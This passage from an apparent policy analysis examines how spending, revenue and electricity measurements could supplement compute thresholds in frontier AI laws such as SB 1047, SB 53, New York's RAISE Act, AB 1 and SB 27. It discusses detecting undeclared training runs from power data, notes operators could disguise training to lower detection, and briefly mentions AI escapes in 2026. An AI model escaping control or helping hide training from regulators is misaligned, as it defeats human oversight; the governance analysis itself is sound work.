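| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million on computing services | Only if its other research costs reached $784 million |
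| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million on compute | Only if its other research costs reached $859 million |

OpenAI's research compute cost more than twenty times as much as Z.ai's, so for these two companies it hardly matters whether a law counts payments or expenses, or whether it includes shares. These details would matter for companies spending close to $1 billion, but companies can pass through that range quickly. At the rate Anthropic's compute costs grew between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, a developer spending $300 million one year would spend about $1.15 billion the next.

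It is therefore important that the sample test covers planned spending. Last year's accounts would make that developer look small until after it had spent the money. Contracts can provide evidence of plans, since developers often sign them more than a year before they use the computing. Anthropic's signed commitments for purchases and leases totalled about $895 billion in the amended filing, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Those contracts run for many years and also cover serving customers, so a regulator would still need to ask how much of the current year's capacity is for research.

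This growth also weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that legislators would seldom need to revise a spending threshold. Even if the list of leading companies changes slowly, their budgets change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow for changes to the amount, and they suggest variations such as counting only compute or requiring a company to pass either of two spending tests.

### Cheap danger and expensive harmlessness

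A spending threshold could miss a small company that makes a dangerous model. MiniMax's research compute cost about 3% of OpenAI's, and a company that distils other developers' models can avoid much of the expense of discovering what works. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that even if dangerous capabilities became cheap, the largest developers would still create distinct risks and need their own rules. If only a manageable number of smaller developers can build such models, they suggest a separate company-based regime for them. If many could, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

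That reply is reasonable for a law about the frontier, but a spending threshold then can't be the only safeguard against dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover MiniMax and Z.ai, but probably also many companies whose models pose little risk. It still wouldn't cover someone who fine-tunes an open model for a few thousand dollars.

The opposite objection is that a large budget may pay for harmless work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition partly addresses this, since a company that spends $1 billion on film recommendation software is not trying to build a model with general intellectual abilities. But the definition includes data other than language, so it might cover a video generator if its developer expects it to learn to reason about the world. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, accounted for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final training runs.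 Counting such a model could determine whether a company near the threshold has to comply.

If the law counts safety research as research spending, a developer that tests its models more thoroughly comes closer to the threshold. Excluding it gives companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, and the two are often hard to tell apart. A company can also spend a great deal on research that fails. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that rules based on one proxy for another tend to drift away from their purpose, and spending is a proxy for effort, which is only a rough guide to capability and risk.

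How much this overreach matters depends on the duties imposed on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from publishing basic safety information to constant supervision like that of nuclear power plants. A company with a $1 billion research budget can easily afford to publish a safety plan and answer a regulator's questions, even if its models turn out to be harmless. It would be much harder to justify requiring the company to obtain a licence, admit inspectors and vet its staff because of its budget alone.

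## Measurements of the electricity used in training

A company's accounts come from the company, usually after it has spent the money, but other organizations also have records of its electricity use. Utilities keep meter readings, grid operators approve connections, local authorities issue permits for backup generators, and satellites photograph cooling equipment. A regulator could compare these records with what a developer reports. But most of the records show how much electricity a building can use, not how much was used to train a particular model.

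### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) for a large data centre. Energy is the total used over time, measured in gigawatt-hours. Training effort corresponds to energy, because a small cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month. Outsiders mostly see power, and usually only the maximum a site can draw. A regulator needs readings from the utility's or operator's meters to find out how much energy the site used.

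A run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips uses about 118 GWh, which is an average of 164 MW over 30 days or 49 MW over 100 days. The table shows the average power for a 100-day run, including cooling, under the same assumptions about chips and servers as before.

| Training compute | B200 chips, 8-bit | H100 chips, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 1.5 MW | 5 MW |
| 10^26 operations | 15 MW | 49 MW |
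| 10^27 operations | 154 MW | 492 MW |

According to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI's energy needs in Europe, the association of European grid operators models data centres individually once they exceed roughly 50 to 100 MW at one connection point. A 100-day run of 10^27 operations at a single site would need more power than that, but a run that only just crossed the American or European compute threshold could take place at a smaller site that grid planners treat as ordinary demand.

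### Published figures for individual models

Most published figures for training electricity are calculated rather than metered. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, including the electricity for whole servers and cooling. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) gives 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, calculated by multiplying 1.08 million chip-hours by the chips' rated power of 400 watts. The two models are about the same size. BLOOM's figure is lower partly because its developers used newer chips and partly because it leaves out cooling and the other parts of the servers.

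The 21.6 GWh figure for Llama 3.1 405B was also calculated from the chips' rated power. Electricity use is harder to estimate for closed models. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) takes its Llama 3 figures from Meta's documentation but relies on secondary public estimates for GPT-4.

The Allen Institute for AI made one of the fuller disclosures of 2025 in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al.). It recorded power use over time while training models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Power use varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum, so assuming rated power throughout would overstate the hardware's electricity use. The paper also reports that development work before the final runs had about half the environmental impact of the final runs.

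Mistral AI, a French developer, published a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model the same year. The analysis gave a single total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training and 18 months of use, so a regulator cannot work out from this total how much electricity was used for training alone.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity bill implies about 310 GWh, which is also a calculation from chip-hours.

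Fine-tuning a model can add noticeably to the electricity used in training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) cites 51,686 kilowatt-hours for training BLOOMZ-7B, a small relative of BLOOM, and another 7,571 for fine-tuning it, about 15% more.

### What the total includes

In a large AI cluster running at its peak, interface estimates, the chips account for about 40% of the facility's power and whole servers for 55 to 65%. The rest goes to cooling, networks, storage and losses in power delivery. Applying those shares to Llama 3.1 405B, along with Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 for total development compute, gives these totals:

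| What the total includes | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| The chips, at rated power | 21.6 GWh |
| Whole servers | 30–35 GWh |
| The whole data centre | 54 GWh |
| The whole data centre, including experiments and failed runs | 65–216 GWh |

The third figure is close to the earlier estimate of 52 GWh. The last figure is much less certain because it depends on how much experimental work a regulator attributes to the model.

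Counting all the electricity a data centre uses also makes the result depend on the building. Power usage effectiveness averaged 1.6 in the EU in 2023, according to Ebert and colleagues, and 1.09 across Google's data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. At those averages, the same servers doing the same work would use 47% more electricity in a European data centre than in one of Google's. Counting only the electricity that reaches the computers would better measure development effort. Otherwise, a developer in a hot climate could cross a threshold with less training than a competitor in a cold one.

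The EU already collects something close to this. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. They normally measure the energy used by the computers at the uninterruptible power supply, which keeps the computers running if the mains fails. Measuring at the computers would be more accurate, but Ebert and colleagues explain that companies renting out data centre space often have no access to their customers' equipment.

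Some environmental totals also include manufacturing. Luccioni and colleagues' estimate of BLOOM's emissions rose from 24.7 to 50.5 tonnes when they added the production of the equipment and the rest of the electricity used to run it. Climate policymakers need the larger number, but a regulator interested in development effort does not, because the electricity used to make a chip is the same whether the chip is then used to train a frontier model or to recommend films.

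Software tools for estimating AI's footprint also differ in what they cover. An overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists EcoLogits, which estimates the impact of running finished models but leaves out training and networking. Because of these differences, a law with an energy threshold could not just refer to "the energy consumption of the model" and let the developer choose the tool.

### How outsiders estimate a data centre's power

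Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

To estimate the power, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment in high-resolution images and count the units and their fans. They have specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw:

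Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI calls the result IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. To get the whole facility's power, it multiplies this by a peak power usage effectiveness of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

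A second source is the air quality permit that American data centres normally need for their diesel generators. The application gives each generator's capacity, and operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is less true of the largest AI data centres. If the number of chips is public, the researchers can also multiply it by the power per server, which they consider more reliable than counting fans.

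Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, from its seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit document indicated. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Where another figure was available for comparison, the estimate from Epoch AI's cooling model was between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is a weaker test than predicting the power of sites it had not checked.

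Overall, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, with 946 MW. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 676 to 1,324 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, above Colossus 2. The difference is within the margin of error, so Colossus 2 could still be the larger site.

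Mistakes can be bigger when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They first treated the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it contained 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The database usually includes only sites that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when construction is finished. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 operations in a few months at a site too small for the database.

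### From a building to a model

A site's power use does not show what its computers are doing. Under the earlier assumptions for B200 chips in 16-bit format, equipment drawing 946 MW could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. Such a run would use less than 1% of the electricity that a site like Colossus 2 can use in a year. An annual total, or even a monthly one, would not show whether the run had taken place.

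The rest of the electricity might go to answering users' questions, running experiments or another company's work. Even a site used only for training may train many models. A developer can also split one run between several sites, so no single meter records all the electricity the run uses.

The owner of a data centre is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so outsiders may know a building's power but not who is using it. German law partly solves this for electricity used in Germany. It requires data centre operators to tell their customers each year how much energy is directly attributable to them, as Ebert and colleagues describe. A regulator could ask a developer for those statements and add them up across sites.

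More efficient chips make it harder to infer training compute from electricity use. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,600 times as many. By the estimates above, Grok 4 needed only about 240 times as much electricity. The gap partly reflects uncertainty in both energy figures, but a regulator who judged the growth in training compute by electricity alone would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven.

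The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A law that applied to sites above a fixed number of megawatts would therefore soon cover many data centres that do mostly routine work.

### Recognising training from its power use

Training and serving customers can produce different patterns of power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results before the next step. Power use rises and falls with each step, about once a second. When a model serves customers, different groups of chips handle separate requests and don't have to synchronize.

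*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, in which power use across the data centre could change instantly by tens of megawatts. The 16,384 chips were rated at about 11 MW in total, or roughly 27 MW with servers and cooling, so swings of that size mean that most of the cluster was starting or stopping together.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether these patterns identify the type of work a single Nvidia H200 chip is doing. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier trained on the recordings distinguished training, serving and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training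 data. The step in which training updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognise, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data and draws less power.

A regulator would find it hard to put a probe on every chip. Chips have built-in power sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings from such sensors, taken once a second, to detect training with a mean accuracy of 98.2%. But the operator's software supplies those readings, so a regulator would have to trust the company it was checking.

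A meter on the whole building avoids this problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that searches the building's power use for the roughly one-second rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of cases where the site was serving customers. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With readings averaged over a full second, the detection rate fell to about a third, and an ordinary electricity bill doesn't show the pattern at all.

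Each test covered five minutes, and a day has 288 such periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at a site doing no large-scale training. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from successive periods, which reduced the false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days.

These results are promising, but neither experiment used real measurements of a whole data centre, which operators treat as proprietary. Gargiulo and Kulp used real measurements of one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated measurements of a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of how a data centre's power varies while it serves customers, and they had not checked it against real recordings.

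The building-level method detects any regular rhythm in electricity use, not only one caused by training. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model could produce a similar rhythm, as could some scientific computing. Small and large training runs both have the rhythm, which is a further problem if a law regulates only the large ones. Both studies found that an operator trying to disguise training could lower the detection rate, usually with some loss of efficiency.

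Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computation it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power measurements alone put only weak bounds on the amount of computation. A meter could give a regulator grounds to ask about an undeclared training run, but it couldn't reliably show whether the run had crossed 10^26 operations.

### The EU's duty to document energy use

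Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in the technical documentation they keep. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this documentation. Providers use it to report training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and to describe their method. A provider that can't make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company withheld critical information may write "N/A", but should state what kind of information is missing. The EU's AI Office and national authorities see the figure only if the AI Office requests it, and must then keep it confidential. Free and open-source models are exempt from this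 part of the code unless they pose systemic risk.

This leaves developers a lot of freedom in choosing a method. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that the technical standards for energy documentation are not yet available and the detailed requirements are still undefined. The Commission held a consultation from April to 15 May 2026 for a study of AI's energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers both training and use. The study could lead to a common measurement framework and an energy label for AI models.

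Allowing developers to estimate energy from compute is reasonable for an environmental record, because a developer that rents chips may have no meter of its own and a rough figure is better than none. But the estimate can't be used to check the compute figure it came from. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations but reports 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. If it calculates energy from the reported operations, the energy figure will be too low by the same proportion, and a regulator comparing the two will find no discrepancy.

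An estimate from chip-hours is slightly better, since a cloud company's invoices can confirm the hours. A reading from a meter that the developer doesn't control is better still. The Commission could ask providers to label each figure as metered, calculated from chip-hours or calculated from operations, and to specify which parts of the data centre it covers. The form asks for a method, which makes such labels possible, but it does not require a meter.

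The separate reports that data centres make to the EU do not depend on a developer's count of operations. But they give annual totals for a whole site, and the EU publishes the sustainability indicators it derives from them only in aggregate. Models sold in Europe may also be trained in data centres in Tennessee or Texas, which don't report to the EU database.

### Looking for undeclared projects

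Measuring electricity use is most useful for finding large undeclared projects. A developer that leaves a training run out of a report still can't easily conceal the cooling equipment, generators and substations of a site that uses several hundred megawatts. People other than the developer hold much of the evidence, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's honesty or its definition of research spending.

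Regulators can also learn about large sites while they are being built. Epoch AI's November ranking includes Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is planned to reach 2,263 MW by 2028. A regulator could ask the owners of such sites well in advance who will use them and whether the work will include training frontier models. Utilities already distinguish between some kinds of computing. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining, and different cost rules can apply to a customer that requested a connection for another purpose but uses it for mining.

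Satellite images also cover places where a regulator has no power to demand accounts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, updated in November 2026, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. This is useful evidence about the scale of Chinese projects, but if Colossus 2 can perform 10^26 operations in under three days, a site with 7% of its capacity could do so in about six weeks. Outside observation could reveal that a country has no site big enough for a quick run of 10^27 operations, but it would rarely rule out a run of 10^26.

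Grid records, including applications for connections, will also miss some of the largest sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the biggest proposals in the first half of the year were still for sites that would generate all their own power off the grid. A regulator could find the gas turbines at such sites through satellite images or, in the United States, through the air quality permits they need.

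An undeclared run inside a known data centre is harder to detect. A site the size of Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in about a month without installing any new equipment. A regulator could ask the operator how much of the site's metered electricity went to training, experiments, serving and outside customers. If the declared work explained only half the electricity, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the records of which jobs ran on which chips. If it explained 95%, the remainder could still be enough for several runs of 10^26 operations over a year, but it could also be the result of a hot summer and an inefficient cooling system.

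## Laws and bills that pair money or energy with compute

Legislators have tried several ways of adding a financial test to a compute threshold. Early bills used the cost of a single training run, later ones used the developer's revenue, and the most recent use its yearly research spending. Electricity has had a much smaller role, and of the laws and bills described here, only the EU's AI Act mentions it as a sign of how much computation a model's training took.

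### Cost and energy in the EU's AI Act

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for such a decision, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and the number of users. Another criterion is the amount of computation used for training, which the Commission can measure in floating-point operations or infer from "a combination of other variables such as estimated cost of training", training time and energy consumption.

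The annex gives no amount in euros or kilowatt-hours. Its only figure is for reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Cost and energy are evidence of how much compute a model used, and would be most useful if the provider had not given the Commission a count of operations.

A regulator can learn more from cost and energy together than from either alone. At the late 2026 prices and power figures used earlier, training on rented H100 chips costs about $1.60 per kilowatt-hour of energy used, and training on rented B200s about $3.70. A regulator who knew both totals could therefore guess which chip the developer used, and from that estimate the number of chip-hours. The regulator still wouldn't know the number format or the utilisation, so the estimate of compute could be wrong by a factor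 of two or more. The method also fails if the developer owns its chips or rents them on a long contract.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that Article 51(3) allows this by delegated act and that the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

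### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's text in AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid.

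This avoided several of the problems with cost estimates. A company that owned its chips would get the same result as one that rented them, and nobody would have to choose a depreciation rate or divide researchers' salaries among models. Because the price was fixed at the start of training, the developer could also tell early whether the law applied. This mattered because some duties began before training, including protecting the model from theft and preparing a way to shut it down completely.

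But the outcome still depended on what "average market price" meant. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s in 8-bit format takes about 35 million chip-hours. It would cost $96 million at the transaction price of mid-October 2026 and $124 million at the median advertised price in the same week, so the bill would have covered the model only at the advertised price. In 16-bit format, the run would have cost more than $100 million at either price.

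A separate test applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. The fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost condition would rarely have changed whether a model was covered, since that much computing costs about $42 million on H100s at $2 an hour.

The $10 million figure also caused what looks like a drafting error. The bill made the original developer responsible for certain "derivatives" of its model, including copies that others had fine-tuned with less compute. But read literally, the definition covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all of them.

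The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes an amendment that allowed a regulator to revise the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. In the later text archived by AGORA, the Government Operations Agency could set a new compute threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold rose only with consumer prices. Computing has tended to get cheaper while consumer prices rise. At the long-run rate of decline, the cost of a $140 million training run would have fallen below $100 million in little more than a year, and the cost test would then have decided which models the law covered.

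Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The cost test made that problem slightly worse, since it could only remove models from the bill's scope. Newsom then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

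### SB 53 looks at revenue instead

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, moved the money test from the model to the company. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that trains or starts to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

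Both groups must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue figure came out of negotiation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to its early analysis of the bill. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million, in place by September 2025, among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments.

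The change could have mattered for Anthropic, which supported the bill. Its 2024 revenue of $386 million was above the first figure and below the second, so it would have avoided the heavier duties if SB 53 had applied in 2025. By the time the law took effect in January 2026, its revenue was far above both.

The September amendments also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggested that a company may far exceed the law's revenue threshold and still have few models subject to its duties.

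SB 53 treats fine-tuning more simply than SB 1047 did. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. So a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting another company's model doesn't take on the duties of the company that trained it. The law has no separate test for a business that spends tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning.

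Another amendment removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year. These are meant to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier and that of "large frontier developer" focused on well-resourced companies. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

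Those instructions could support changing the money test as well as the compute test. Revenue is a simple measure but a poor guide to whether a frontier developer is well-resourced. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. More than three weeks before that date, California legislators introduced bills to change the definitions.

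### New York drops its cost floor, and Illinois follows California

New York's RAISE Act originally had more elaborate spending thresholds than SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The law's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

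No other law or bill described here mentions distillation so directly. The $5 million floor meant that a company would not come under the law just because an employee had spent a few hundred dollars distilling a large open model. The distillation provision would have allowed New York to regulate a leading developer's widely sold model even if it was trained with relatively little compute, such as one of Meta's smaller Llama 4 models, provided that training its teacher model had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

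The clause would have done much less about small companies that distil other developers' models. A company that spent $6 million on one such model would have had a frontier model but remained far below the $100 million total. The total had no time limit, so a company that kept distilling would have reached it, but only after about 17 models at $6 million each.

In March 2026 New York amended the law before it took effect. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the amendments replaced the $100 million cost floor and the distillation clause with California's language. Developers now have a common definition across the two states, but it excludes any student model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable its teacher was. New York's original law had partly closed that gap.

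Removing the cost floor had the opposite effect, because a run of 10^26 operations now counts even if it costs less than $100 million. New York no longer has to estimate the run's cost at cloud prices. It identifies large developers by their yearly revenue, again with a threshold of $500 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, uses a definition matching the one in California's SB 53. The main difference is that Illinois requires the companies covered to undergo audits, a requirement California had dropped from SB 53 to reduce opposition. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

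### Proposals in Congress

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress from both parties released in June 2026. The draft also started with California's thresholds, and would have applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than roughly 10^26 operations.

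In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that the bill kept the threshold of more than 10^26 operations but would let the Department of Commerce change it by rule. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill has three categories of developer, up from two in the earlier draft. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the very largest would have to hire licensed independent verifiers.

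Dividing developers by size makes the exact compute threshold less important. If a regulator set it too low, a small developer would have to write some reports but would not need to pay for an outside verifier. Setting it too high would be more serious, because a developer below it would not be in any of the three categories.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. SB 53 counts gross revenue, so it would treat a large retailer or bank that had trained one big model for its own use as a large developer. Counting only AI-related revenue would exclude such a company.

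In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, despite its lower compute threshold. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the government would need to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. A low threshold can therefore bring many models under a law that demands little of their developers. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

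The federal proposals also affect whether the states' definitions stay in force. Hashim notes that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would instead set a federal floor for AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The dispute over 10^25

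David Sacks attacked the lower threshold the day after the draft leaked. In a post partly quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had appealed for federal legislation. By then, EconoTimes reports, he was also arguing that the costs could give better-funded laboratories a competitive advantage.

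Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer an extraordinary amount of compute. At late 2026 rental prices, a training run of that size costs about $10 million to $28 million, which many start-ups can raise. A law that used 10^25 alone to decide who needed outside auditors and a large compliance department would have the effect he describes.

Anthropic's published framework combines a training compute threshold with financial ones. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations remains exempt unless it also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion. Even Z.ai and MiniMax reported spending well below $1 billion on research compute. The framework would also give smaller companies a competitive advantage, since the largest laboratories would bear costs that their smaller rivals avoided.

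The "eventually" part of Sacks's objection is harder to answer, because a fixed size test will cover more companies as research budgets grow. Companies that large could still afford to comply, so the better argument for raising the threshold later would be that regulators had too many companies to supervise.

How well a size test protects start-ups also depends on which duties it controls. The EU has no test of company size, so even a small provider above 10^25 FLOP has to contest the classification or accept the additional duties. In a law with two or more tiers, the size test may protect a start-up from the heaviest duties but not the others. Sacks's objection is stronger against such a law than against Anthropic's framework.

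### AB 1 replaces revenue with research spending

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, has two tiers of this kind. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

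Under Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), some requirements would apply to every frontier developer, but the strongest would apply only to large ones, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside these large companies. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and report critical incidents within 24 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include the escapes of summer 2026.

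Changing the money test changes which companies count as large developers. A laboratory with no sales and a research budget of $800 million is not a large developer under SB 53, but would be one under AB 1 once it trained a model above 10^25. A company with $600 million in revenue from other business and a $20 million AI team could be a large developer under SB 53 if it trained a model above 10^26, but would have only the lighter duties under AB 1.

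The $100 million threshold is low for a test of research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested $1 billion, which Anthropic's framework also uses. At $100 million, whether a company needs an evaluator in its offices could depend on how "frontier" research is defined. MiniMax's $141 million of research compute is above the threshold. But if video work didn't count, and its share of research compute was the same as its share of compute for final training runs, about $85 million would remain. Whether MiniMax exceeded the threshold might then depend on its salaries.

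Lowering the compute threshold would cover Claude models that, by McCandlish's account, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as they used more than 10^25. It would also cover start-ups that can afford a $20 million training run but not much more. The effect on them would depend on how much work the lighter duties require. A duty to report incidents takes little work if none occur, but a thorough assessment of catastrophic risk could take a significant share of a small company's staff time.

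### SB 27 and the $1 billion test

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. The bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

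*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "very large frontier developer" as one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last twelve months. This spending includes compute and staff compensation.

Including staff costs makes a considerable difference. If they made up 30% of a company's research spending, near the low end of Cottier and colleagues' estimates, the company would reach $1 billion with $700 million of compute. The total would also depend on how the law valued pay in shares.

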